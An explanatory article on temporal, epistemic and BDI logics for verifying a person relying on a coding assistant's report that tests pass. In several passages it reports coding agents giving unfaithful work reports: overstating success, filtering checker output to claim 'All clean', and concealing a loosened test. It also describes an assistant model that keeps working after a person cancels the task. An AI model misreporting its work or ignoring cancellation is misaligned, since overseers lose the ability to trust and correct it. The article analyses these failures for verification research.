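# Formal logics of belief, intention and trust for verifying human-AI interaction

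## What does it mean to check a property of a human working with an AI system?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to check whether a system does what its designers require. An engineer models the system, writes the requirement as a formula, and uses software to check whether the model satisfies the formula. Hardware and software companies use the technique on circuits, device drivers and communication protocols. Researchers have since extended the underlying logics to cover what agents know, believe, intend and trust, and have applied them to teams of people and machines. A formula in these logics can describe what a person thinks a machine has done as well as what the machine did. This is important for capable AI systems because two things people want to prevent, excessive dependence on a system and deception by it, partly involve mental states such as belief and trust.

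A small example contains most of the difficulties. A coding assistant, *a*, finishes a change to a program and tells a person, *h*, that the tests pass (*p*). *h* can rely on the report and deploy the code (put it into live use), or she can run the tests herself first.

Reports like this one are often wrong in some respect. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work in real sessions. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records in 37.24% of the reports. They also classified 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. Most of these claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, and 21 misreported the outcome of a check. In one, the agent filtered a code checker's output down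 to a line showing only that the check had run, and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error.

Checking everything is not very practical either. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. *p* is also a narrower proposition than "the code is right". In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop software in stages, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed a hidden set of tests, barely more than the 50.4% pass rate across all stages. So even a true report of *p* may be weak evidence that the program works, and a careful modeller would represent correctness as a separate proposition.

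### States, paths and temporal operators

A state-transition model has three parts: a finite set of states, a relation that gives each state's possible next states, and a set of labels that record which basic facts are true in each state. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), requires every state to have at least one successor, so that every path through the model can continue forever. Four states are enough to model the coding assistant.

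| State | Label | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | working | *a* is changing the code | s1 |
| s1 | reported | *a* has told *h* that the tests pass | s2 if *h* checks, s3 if she relies |
| s2 | checked | *h* has run the tests herself | s3 if they pass, s0 if they fail |
| s3 | deployed | the code is in live use | s3 |

A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the transitions. If *h* relies on the first report, the path is s0, s1, s3, s3 and so on. If she checks and the tests pass, it is s0, s1, s2, s3, s3 and so on.

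Temporal logic adds to the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") a few operators that look along a path. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, take next and until as basic and define the other two from them:

- ○φ ("next") is true at a position if φ is true at the following position.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that one.
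- ◇φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later position. It abbreviates *true* U φ.
- □φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

Many papers write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □. Useful requirements tend to nest these operators. For example, □(request → ◇response) means that every request is eventually followed by a response, and □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring. Engineers also distinguish safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

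In linear-time logic (LTL), a formula describes a single path, and a model satisfies the formula if every path from the starting state does. Branching-time logic treats the future as a tree. Its best-known version, computation tree logic (CTL), puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator: A for "on all paths from here" and E for "on at least one". A◇deployed therefore means that deployment is inevitable, and E◇deployed means that it is possible. Some requirements need branching time, such as A□E◇deployed, which means that deployment remains possible from every state the process can reach. Clarke and colleagues give a property of the same form, that a system can always restart, as an example of one that LTL cannot express.

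### Checking four states

Model checking automatically decides whether a model satisfies a formula. For example, the requirement that nothing goes live before *a* has reported is written ¬deployed U reported. Every path from s0 begins s0, s1. Since "deployed" is false at s0 and "reported" is true at s1, the formula holds.

A natural first attempt to formalize "no untested code goes live" is ¬deployed U checked. This formula fails, and the model checker returns the path s0, s1, s3 as a counterexample, in which *a* reports, *h* relies on the report, and the code goes live though nobody, except perhaps *a*, has run the tests. Clarke and colleagues consider such counterexamples invaluable for debugging and note that some people use model checkers only to get them.

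The attempt is also flawed. On the path s0, s1, s2, s0, s1, s3, *h* checks the first version and the tests fail. The assistant revises the code and reports again, but this time *h* accepts the report without checking, and the untested code goes live. The formula ¬deployed U checked is still true on this path, because a check came before deployment. The formula that matches the English is □(reported → (¬deployed U checked)), which requires a fresh check after every report. Such mistakes are common when language models do the translating. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, call specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though nearly all were grammatical. These errors are hard to notice because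 a proof can be valid even when it is about the wrong formula.

The procedure is simple enough to run by hand. To test A◇deployed, it starts with the set of states where "deployed" is already true, which is {s3}, and repeatedly adds any state whose next states are all in the set. State s1 does not qualify, because it can lead to s2, and s2 does not qualify, because it can lead back to s0. No state is added, so the procedure stops, and the formula fails because s0 is outside the set. The counterexample is the loop s0, s1, s2, s0 and so on, in which *h* always checks and the tests always fail. To test E◇deployed, the procedure adds any state with *at least one* next state in the set. This adds s1 and s2 first, then s0. Deployment is possible from every state, so A□E◇deployed holds. The set can only grow and the model is finite, so the procedure always ends, but realistic systems can have so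 many states that it requires a lot of computation.

### Putting numbers on the choices

That endless loop is a legitimate counterexample, but few project managers would worry about it. Probabilistic logics deal with this by attaching a probability to each transition and adding an operator P≥q. The formula P≥q(φ) is true in a state if the paths from that state satisfy φ with probability at least q. Suppose *h* checks 70% of reports, and 20% of her checks find failing tests. One trip round the loop then has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability of going round forever is zero. So P≥1(◇deployed) is true even though A◇deployed is false.

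The same numbers give a less comfortable answer about untested code. Let x be the probability, starting from a report, that no untested code ever goes live. For that to happen *h* must check, and then either the tests pass or the process returns to a new report and the same question arises again:

x = 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2x), which gives x = 0.56 / 0.86 ≈ 0.65.

The model satisfies the requirement with P≥0.6 and violates it with P≥0.9.

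If nobody knows how often *h* checks, the modeller can leave that choice open and keep probabilities only for the tests. *The P operator*, a manual page for the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM, explains that the bound must then hold for every strategy, meaning every rule that settles the open choices. An *h* who always checks keeps untested code out with probability 1, but an *h* who always relies does so with probability 0, so no lower bound above zero holds for every strategy. Any useful guarantee here has to assume something about the person.

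### Requirements that mention minds

"No untested code goes live" is about events, and ordinary temporal logic can express it. "*h* never relies while *a* believes that *p* is false" and "*a* never tells *h* that *p* unless *a* believes *p*" also depend on what the assistant believes. Two runs could contain the same events (the assistant reports *p*, *p* is false, *h* deploys) and differ only in whether the assistant believed *p*, which would make its report an honest mistake.

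A test case in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) is similar to the running example. An AI agent has to check some code and send a release owner a note on the tests. If the agent reports a pass, she switches on a programming challenge for 40,000 students. An earlier change had loosened one failing test to accept 784 as well as 576, and the tests now passed. The model under evaluation, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed the loosened check and still told the release owner that the tests had not changed. The sequence of events doesn't show whether the model wrongly concluded that the test had always been like that, or believed one thing and reported another.

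Logicians add operators to express such requirements. B_i φ means that agent *i* believes φ, K_i φ that *i* knows φ, and Say_ij φ that *i* tells *j* that φ. With "relies" as a label for states in which *h* has accepted the report unchecked, the two requirements become □¬(relies ∧ B_a ¬p) and □(Say_ah p → B_a p). An ordinary label such as "a-believes-not-p" would be enough for a single belief, but nothing would connect the labels to one another. A model could then mark *a* as knowing *p* in a state where *p* is false, and "*h* believes that *a* believes *p*" would need another label.

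Possible-worlds models get all of these from one relation per agent, which gives, for each state, the states that the agent considers possible there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) states the rule that an agent knows φ in a state if φ is true in every state compatible with the agent's information. Suppose the tests pass in state u and fail in state v, but *h* has the same report in front of her in both and the two states look the same to her. Before she checks, her information fits both, so at u she does not know *p*, although *p* is true. The assistant has run the tests and can tell u from v, so at u it knows *p*. If *h* takes the report at face value, her beliefs allow only u, even when the actual state is v. At v she then falsely believes *p* while the assistant believes ¬*p*, and if she relies there she violates the requirement. Knowledge cannot be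 false in this way, because the states a knower considers possible always include the actual one.

In such a model, "*a* believes" refers to a relation that the modeller has supplied. Whether a language model contains anything that corresponds to this relation is an empirical question, which the logic does not settle.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the usual vocabulary for describing people who depend on machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. The four-state model includes reliance, which is a behaviour, as the step from s1 to s3, but it does not represent trust.

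How much a person trusts an assistant often doesn't match how she uses it. *h* may trust the assistant completely but run the tests because her employer requires it, or doubt it but deploy because the deadline is in an hour. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that measure trust by how often developers accept generated code, since many developers use these tools despite distrusting their accuracy. People also rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort, according to research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). An acceptance rate alone is therefore poor evidence of what anyone thinks of the assistant.

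Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They call too little trust "distrust" (many later writers prefer "undertrust") and give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A developer with highly specific trust would judge "the tests pass" and "the job is done" separately, which seems wise since many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated success.

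Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour. It means that *h* relies on *a* when, and only when, *a*'s actual reliability in the situation justifies it. A single outcome does not show whether she got this right, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly and a good result may have been luck. If the assistant's test reports are right 99 times in 100 and a mistake wastes ten minutes, it is reasonable for her to rely on a report, even one that turns out to be wrong. If a mistake takes down a hospital's records, 99% may not be enough. The definition depends on both the assistant's actual reliability and the stakes, and a record of what she did contains neither.

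### What a verified property depends on

A model checker tests a property of a model, and the result applies to the actual team only as far as the model's assumptions do. The weakest of these assumptions usually concern the person. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way of handling this, assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the engineer proves that the system behaves properly provided its input meets a stated condition. If the input breaks the condition, the guarantee no longer holds. The condition is hard to write when the input comes from a person, because there is no model of a typical person, whereas robots of a given type are much alike.

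Operators also grow less cautious as a machine becomes familiar, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe. Suppose that after some months of good reports *h* checks 30% of them instead of 70%, while the assistant remains as reliable as before. The equation becomes x = 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2x), and the probability that no untested code goes live falls from about 0.65 to about 0.26.

Other failures go undetected because a model checker can explore only the behaviours that somebody has written into the model. In the case of the loosened test, a release owner who ran the tests herself would have seen them pass, and the requirement that no untested code goes live would still have held when the code reached the 40,000 students. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same limitation in a probabilistic model of a domestic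 robot and the people around it.

Crude models can still be useful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study in which low-fidelity simulations reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field tests. Those bugs concerned a robot and its surroundings, though, and there is less reason to expect crude models of people's habits to work as well. Written assumptions can also be monitored. Luckcuck and colleagues describe software that runs alongside a ground robot and looks for mismatches between the verified model and the world. A similar monitor for the coding assistant could track how often *h* checks and raise an alarm when the rate drops below the 70% assumed in calculating the 0.65 figure.

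## How do logics describe what an agent knows and believes over time?

In the earlier test report example, the modeller stipulated which states each agent considers possible. In an interpreted system, this follows from the information each agent has. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out this approach in their 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and many later logics of knowledge and time build on it.

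*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, 2004) defines knowledge over time using states and runs. Each agent has a local state, which contains the information it has at that moment. The environment also has a state, which covers everything else that matters, such as messages in transit. A global state combines all of these states. A run assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a point is a run at a particular time. Two points look the same to an agent if its local state is the same in both. As before, the agent *knows* φ if φ is true at every point that looks the same to it.

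Temporal operators also apply to runs, so one formula can combine time and knowledge. For example, □(reported → ◇(K_h p ∨ K_h ¬p)) means that after every report, *h* eventually finds out whether the tests pass. The formula is false on any run where she relies on the report and never checks the tests again.

### Four states after a report

Suppose the assistant has just reported that the tests pass. Whether they do (*p*) is part of the environment, and the assistant's record of the test run is part of its local state. The record can be wrong because a filter cut the failures out of the output, or because it shows an old failure that a later edit fixed. The tests may pass or fail and the record may show either, which gives four global states. *h*'s local state is the same in all four because she has seen only the report.

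| State | Tests | Assistant's record | B_a p | K_h p | B_h p | B_h B_a p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | pass | pass | true | false | true | true |
| w2 | fail | pass | true | false | true | true |
| w3 | fail | fail | false | false | true | true |
| w4 | pass | fail | false | false | true | true |

K_h p is false everywhere, because all four states look the same to *h* and the tests fail in two of them. The assistant doesn't know *p* either, even at w1, because it can't tell w1 from w2. It knew *p* in the earlier two-state model only because that model left out faulty records. What an agent "knows" therefore depends on which possibilities the modeller has included.

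Belief requires a second, narrower relation, which picks out the states an agent considers possible. Suppose the assistant trusts its record, so it considers only w1 possible if the record shows a pass and only w3 if it shows a failure. *h* believes the report and considers only w1 possible. She therefore believes *p* in all four states, but is wrong at w2 and w3.

To evaluate B_h B_a p, we look first at the states *h* considers possible, which is only w1, and then at the states the assistant considers possible from w1, which is also only w1. Since *p* is true at w1, the formula is true in every row. At w3 and w4, *h*'s belief about the assistant is mistaken.

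A more careful *h* might think the assistant sincere but doubt its records, so she would consider both w1 and w2 possible. B_h B_a p would still be true, but B_h p would be false, and she would have a reason to run the tests herself.

### Why belief needs different axioms

The standard logic of knowledge is called S5 and the standard logic of belief KD45.

| Axiom | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) |
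|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ) → K_i ψ | B_i φ ∧ B_i(φ → ψ) → B_i ψ |
| Truth | K_i φ → φ | none |
| Consistency | follows from truth | ¬B_i *false* |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | B_i φ → B_i B_i φ |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | ¬B_i φ → B_i ¬B_i φ |

Both logics also have a rule that agents know, or believe, every logically valid formula.

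*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes the truth axiom as the main property philosophers use to distinguish knowledge from belief. A logic of belief has to drop this axiom to allow states like w2, where *h* believes *p* and *p* is false. A logic that kept it could describe an *h* who is unsure but not one who is wrong, so it could not describe overtrust. Dropping the axiom changes the model only slightly. In the single-agent models in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella), an S5 agent considers every state in the model possible, including the actual one, while a KD45 agent has to consider at least one state possible, and the actual state may not be among them.

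The consistency axiom also has practical value. In *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, Qu and Veres (2018) warn that inconsistent beliefs can lead a robot to a wrong plan, such as driving into an obstacle it could have avoided.

KD45 agents are still oddly confident in their own beliefs. For any *p*, an agent *h* believes "if I believe *p*, then *p* is true". If she believes *p*, she accepts this conditional because she believes its second half. If she doesn't believe *p*, negative introspection makes her believe that she doesn't, so she accepts the conditional because she believes its first half is false.

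Using S5 and KD45 together causes a worse problem, because nobody in such a model can wrongly believe that she knows something. Suppose *h* believes that she knows *p*. Her beliefs are consistent, so she does not also believe that she doesn't know *p*. Since people believe whatever they know, she doesn't *know* that she doesn't know *p*, and by negative introspection she does know *p*. Real people often think they know things they don't, and this is a large part of what overtrust means. To represent such mistakes, a modeller has to weaken an axiom, and negative introspection for knowledge is the natural candidate.

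### Learning, forgetting and being wrong

Now *h* runs the tests, and we assume that her own run is reliable. Her local state then includes the result, so she knows whether *p* is true, but she still doesn't know what the assistant believed. If the tests fail, she can't tell w2, where the assistant made an honest mistake, from w3, where it contradicted its own record, unless she sees that record.

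A failure also contradicts her beliefs, because her test has ruled out w1, the only state she considered possible. With no states left, she would believe every formula, including *false*, which violates the consistency axiom. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that there is a clear account of how actions update knowledge, but that beliefs may be wrong and may then need revising. The modeller has to supply a rule for which state *h* considers possible next. If it is w2, she will blame the assistant's records, and if it is w3, she will doubt its honesty.

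What *h* knows next week depends on her memory. An agent has perfect recall if its local state encodes everything it has experienced so far. Suppose a first report turns out to be wrong and the assistant sends a second. If *h* has perfect recall, she knows that the first report was wrong when she reads the second. If her local state is just "there is a report in front of me", she can't distinguish reading the second report from reading the first, and she has forgotten that the first was wrong. An assistant that starts each session with no record of the last one is in a similar position.

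Perfect recall adds an axiom that links knowledge to time. If agents also always know the time, Halpern and colleagues show that K_i ○φ → ○K_i φ is valid. If *h* knows today that the tests will pass tomorrow, then tomorrow she will know that they pass. The converse, ○K_i φ → K_i ○φ, holds for agents that never learn anything, and *h* violates it whenever she runs a test whose result she could not predict. Even with perfect recall, some knowledge is temporary. In Halpern and Moses's example, a processor knows that its clock shows 3. At 4 o'clock it no longer knows this, but it knows that it once did.

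Neither extreme describes a person well. Perfect recall is the safer assumption for determining what an observer could possibly find out. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, 2026) uses it for problems such as opacity, where an observer who sees only part of an execution reasons about events that may have happened earlier. Perfect recall is also computationally demanding, because a growing history may need an unlimited number of local states. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, combines knowledge with past and future operators for monitors, which have observed only the beginning of a run.

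### What a whole group knows

Two agents can know something between them that neither knows alone. Suppose the assistant knows that it loosened a check, and *h* knows that loosening that check makes the test result worthless. Together they have *distributed knowledge* that the result is worthless, but *h* may deploy anyway. *Common knowledge*, the strongest form of group knowledge, requires that everyone knows φ, that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

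The muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses analyse, shows why the levels in between matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, since for all she knew her own forehead was clean. After the announcement, she knows that he knows. When Bob can't answer the first question, she works out that he must see mud on her, and both children answer the second question correctly. Telling each child privately would not have helped. For the same reason, posting a test result in a shared channel can achieve more than sending it to each person separately.

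Common knowledge is hard to get by sending messages. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals will win only if they attack together, and their messenger may be captured on any trip. General A sends a plan, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived. B confirms, but now needs to know that the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows". Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. *Common knowledge revisited* points out that to gain common knowledge, each participant would seem to have to learn infinitely many new facts.

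Real teams can coordinate without common knowledge because they rarely need to act at exactly the same time. Halpern and Moses define states of knowledge that are weaker than common knowledge but enough for actions that happen eventually or within a fixed time of one another. In *Knowledge in multi-robot systems*, Cignarale, Felber and colleagues (2025) derive conditions on knowledge that are sufficient for robots to gather in approximately the same place. An engineer who writes requirements for a person and an assistant should usually specify one or two levels of nested knowledge rather than common knowledge.

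### Degrees of belief

So far *h* either believes *p* or doesn't, which is too crude for deciding whether a check is worth ten minutes. One remedy is to give each state a probability. The belief function in the trust logic PRTL* does this for a system's possible paths. Suppose *h* gives w1 a probability of 0.90, w2 0.05, w3 0.03 and w4 0.02. Her probability for *p* is then 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, and her probability that the assistant believes *p* is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95.

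Defining belief as probability above some threshold breaks the distribution axiom. With a threshold of 0.91, *h* believes *p* and believes B_a p, but does not believe both are true, because both are true only at w1.

Exact figures like these also suggest more precision than anyone has. *PDT Logic* (Martiny and Möller, 2016) uses intervals instead. PDT stands for "probabilistic doxastic temporal", and "doxastic" means "about belief". The logic represents time explicitly and covers beliefs about facts, other agents' beliefs and temporal rules. For example, *h* might give a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 to the rule that a reported pass is followed by a pass in the nightly run, then change the interval as the results come in.

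### Agents who believe every consequence

The distribution axiom and the rule about valid formulas together make agents *logically omniscient*, meaning they believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Jaakko Hintikka identified this problem in 1962. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that the problem is broader than closure under implication, since agents in these logics also can't believe a sentence without believing every logically equivalent one.

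Logical omniscience describes people badly, as code review shows. A program's text and the rules of its language determine what the program does with a given input, so a logically omniscient *h* who had read both would know about every bug and would never need a test. Standard probability theory doesn't solve the problem, because it requires logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities.

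Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition is idealized, since it ascribes knowledge to a processor that may not have computed it or be aware of it. The definition works for proving that something is impossible, because an agent that can't succeed when it knows all the consequences of its information can't succeed when it knows fewer. It is much less safe for positive claims about people, because a proof that *h* "knows" about a fault may mean only that the fault can be deduced from a 10,000-line log on her screen.

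Awareness logics give each agent a set of formulas that it is aware of. The agent knows φ only if φ is in that set and is true in every state the agent considers possible. An *h* who has never heard of race conditions (bugs that depend on timing) then knows nothing about them, even if her information implies facts about them. Halpern and Pucella think awareness works reasonably well for such missing concepts. They also discuss algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows the formulas for which its own procedure returns "Yes". This seems a better fit for an *h* who has the concepts but lacks the time to work out what follows from them.

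With either approach, the modeller has to explain where the awareness set or the procedure comes from. Halpern and Pucella also show that, without further restrictions, both approaches can reproduce any finite list of beliefs, including contradictory ones. No axiom about knowledge then holds, and the logic cannot be used to predict anything about *h*.

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts from each agent's belief base, the set of formulas it *explicitly* believes. Here, Δ_i φ means that agent i explicitly believes φ. The agent considers a state possible if every formula in its base is true there and the state fits the common ground, which all the agents take for granted. It *implicitly* believes whatever is true in all those states.

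Suppose *h*'s base contains Δ_a p ("the assistant believes that the tests pass") and Δ_a p → p ("if the assistant believes that the tests pass, they do"). Every state that satisfies both formulas also satisfies *p*, so she implicitly believes *p*. She explicitly believes it only once she draws the conclusion and adds it to her base. Without the second formula, she is the careful *h* who thinks the assistant is sincere but doubts its records.

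This approach has the advantage of explaining where the possible states come from, which Lorini criticises ordinary possible-worlds models for failing to do. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) points out that interpreted systems also compute the accessibility relation from a description of the state. But the approach does not fully solve the original problem. Implicit belief is still logically omniscient, while explicit belief obeys no logical laws, since a base can contain *p* ∧ *q* without containing *p*. A real reviewer has drawn only some of the conclusions that follow from her beliefs, and neither operator represents which ones.

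Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) add weights to the formulas and pool the bases of a group. The strength of a group's belief is the most weight one could remove from the pool, whichever formulas one chose, without losing the conclusion. In their example, four committee members agree that a project deserves funding if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Suppose each holds this rule with weight 3, Ann believes with weight 2 that the idea is innovative, and Bob believes with weight 4 that the team is strong. Together they believe with strength 1 that the project deserves funding, because removing Ann's opinion, which has weight 2, is enough to lose the conclusion. If Cath denies that the idea is innovative and John denies that the team is strong, each with weight 1, the four contradict one another. Removing both objections restores consistency, and the total weight removed,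 2, measures their disagreement.

This kind of strength measures how well a conclusion survives the loss of information, not how probable it is. It also depends on adding up the members' weights, and Lorini and Rozplokhas state that this assumes the members are independent. Two reviewers who have read the same summary from an assistant are not independent, so the sum would count the summary twice.

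### Explainability as something a user comes to know

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, use the knowledge operator to state when a system is explainable. With *h* as the user, their central formula is

□(ψ → ∃X. K_h(X causes ψ)).

Whenever the outcome ψ occurs, there is some X that *h* knows to be its cause. X describes her own actions, and "causes" is counterfactual, so X identifies what she would have had to do differently to avoid ψ. If ψ is a failed deployment, X might be that she did not run the tests after the last report. Because ∃X is outside K_h, the same X must be the cause in every execution that she can't tell apart from the actual one. K_h(∃X. X causes ψ) would require only that she knows there is some cause.

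The main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. A losing bidder wants to know how early she should have bid. If she can see only her own bids and whether the auction is open, she can't work this out, so the formula expressing that she can is false. If all bids are public, the formula holds, but the bidders have no privacy. A third version announces when the first bid arrives but not who made it. This satisfies the formula and, with three or more bidders, protects privacy. With two, a bidder who has not bid can infer that the other has. With five bidders, the prototype took between 7.24 and 8.03 seconds to check the formula, depending on the version.

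In this work, K_h is defined for an agent with perfect recall and logical omniscience. A successful check therefore shows that *h* receives enough information for an ideal reasoner to identify the cause, so the 10,000-line log could pass. K_h also can't represent a user's initial false belief. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with users who disagree with a robot about the state of the world, and argues that a good explanation has to be relevant to the user's mental model.

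Suppose *h* wrongly believes that the deployment system reruns all the tests (*r*). An ideal reasoner could work out from the log why the deployment failed, but *h* may only be puzzled by it. A requirement for her case has to include her beliefs, for example □((ψ ∧ ¬r ∧ B_h r) → ◇¬B_h r), which means that whenever a deployment fails while she holds this false belief, she eventually gives it up.

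## How do logics define goals and intentions?

What an agent does depends on its goals and how firmly it is committed to them, as well as on its beliefs. For example, an assistant that believes the tests fail might keep fixing the code, give up, or loosen a check until the tests pass.

Most philosophical theories reduced intention to some combination of belief and desire. Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that this leaves out commitment. A person can have conflicting desires and never act on some of them, but an intention is a partial plan she has settled on, and it guides her later planning. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists the ways it does this. She has to work out how to carry out the intention, she rules out other intentions that conflict with it, and she keeps track of whether she has succeeded. An assistant that intends to have the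 tests passing by noon must therefore work out how, turn down a rewrite that would leave them failing until evening, and try something else if its first fix fails.

### Building intention out of belief and choice

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of belief, goals and time. Each possible world in its models is a complete, linear course of events, past and future. An agent *a* considers some of these worlds possible and chooses some of those. Goal_a p is true if *p* is true in every world that *a* has chosen.

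The chosen worlds are always among those the agent considers possible, a condition called *realism*. Realism stops an agent from aiming at something it believes impossible, but it also makes B_a p → Goal_a p valid, so an assistant that believes the office closes at six also has the office closing at six as a "goal". As defined so far, a goal is anything true in all the chosen worlds, and the next definitions narrow this down.

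An *achievement goal* is something the agent wants to make true:

AGoal_a p = B_a ¬p ∧ Goal_a(¬p ∧ ◇p)

In words, the assistant believes that *p* is false now, and in every future it has chosen, *p* is false now and true later.

A *persistent goal* adds commitment:

PGoal_a p = AGoal_a p ∧ Before(B_a p ∨ B_a □¬p, ¬Goal_a(¬p ∧ ◇p))

The new part means that the assistant cannot give up the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

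An *intention to do an action* e is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

I_a e = PGoal_a Done_a((B_a Happens_a e)?; e)

The question mark tests whether a condition holds at that moment, and the semicolon means "followed by". The assistant is committed to having done e immediately after believing that it was about to do e. The belief is required so that accidents don't count as carrying out the intention. For example, an assistant committed to deleting an old file has not carried out its intention if a script it runs for some other purpose happens to delete the file.

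An *intention to bring about* *p* needs a longer formula, because the agent may not know yet which action will work:

I_a p = PGoal_a ∃e Done_a([B_a ∃e′ Happens_a(e′; p?) ∧ ¬Goal_a ¬Happens_a(e; p?)]?; e; p?)

Here the assistant is committed to having done something, e, that made *p* true. Just before doing e, it must have believed it was about to do something that would make *p* true, and its goals must not have ruled out making *p* true by doing e.

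Cohen and Levesque call an agent *fanatically* committed if it drops a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If *h* cancels the task of fixing the tests, a fanatical assistant will carry on, because her message gives it no evidence that the tests pass or that they never will. They also define a *relativized* commitment, which the agent may also drop when it believes that some further condition holds, such as that *h* no longer wants the tests fixed.

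### Choices as branches

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic concept, not defined in terms of anything else. Belief, goal and intention each have their own relation to possible worlds, and each world is a tree of possible futures instead of a single line. This separates what the agent is unsure about from what it can choose. La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, adapt an example from Rao and Georgeff in which a household robot can fetch a beer or open the front door. The robot doesn't know whether there is beer in the refrigerator or whether anyone is at the door, so it considers four worlds possible. Each world has branches for going to the refrigerator and for going to the door.

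Wanting something removes branches from a tree, and committing to it removes more. Rao and Georgeff require every world that the agent believes possible to have a goal world inside it, meaning the same tree with some branches possibly removed. Every goal world must have an intention world inside it in the same way. They call the condition on beliefs and goals *strong realism*. Together the two conditions make these formulas valid:

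Goal_a E◇p → B_a E◇p and I_a E◇p → Goal_a E◇p

If the robot's goals include the option of eventually having a beer, it believes that this option exists, but it need not believe that it will get a beer. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, beliefs imply goals instead, which is how the office's closing time became a goal.

A further axiom connects intention to behaviour by requiring an agent to attempt any basic action it intends to do now. The trees label failed actions separately from successful ones because failing has its own consequences. As Rao and Georgeff note, a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails is in a very different position from one who never tried.

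### When may an agent give up?

Cohen and Levesque build persistence into the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff put it in separate axioms, so that a modeller can describe agents with different kinds of commitment. This is their axiom for a *single-minded* agent:

I_a A◇p → A(I_a A◇p U (B_a p ∨ ¬B_a E◇p))

If the assistant intends that *p* will inevitably come about, then on every path it keeps this intention until it believes *p* or no longer believes that *p* is possible. U is weaker here than the usual "until" because it also allows the intention to last forever. The other two kinds differ only in the condition after U.

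| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | What the assistant does if *h* cancels the task |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes *p* | carries on |
| Single-minded | it believes *p*, or no longer believes *p* possible | carries on while it thinks the tests could pass |
| Open-minded | it believes *p*, or no longer has *p* as a goal | may stop, if her message changes its goals |

Agents can also mix these. Rao and Georgeff describe one that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

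Another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms rules out endless procrastination by requiring every intention to end at some point. A blindly committed agent can end an intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so they can prove that such an agent will inevitably come to believe *p*. The theorem doesn't guarantee that *p* is true. If the tests can never pass, an assistant that satisfies these axioms will still end up falsely believing that they do.

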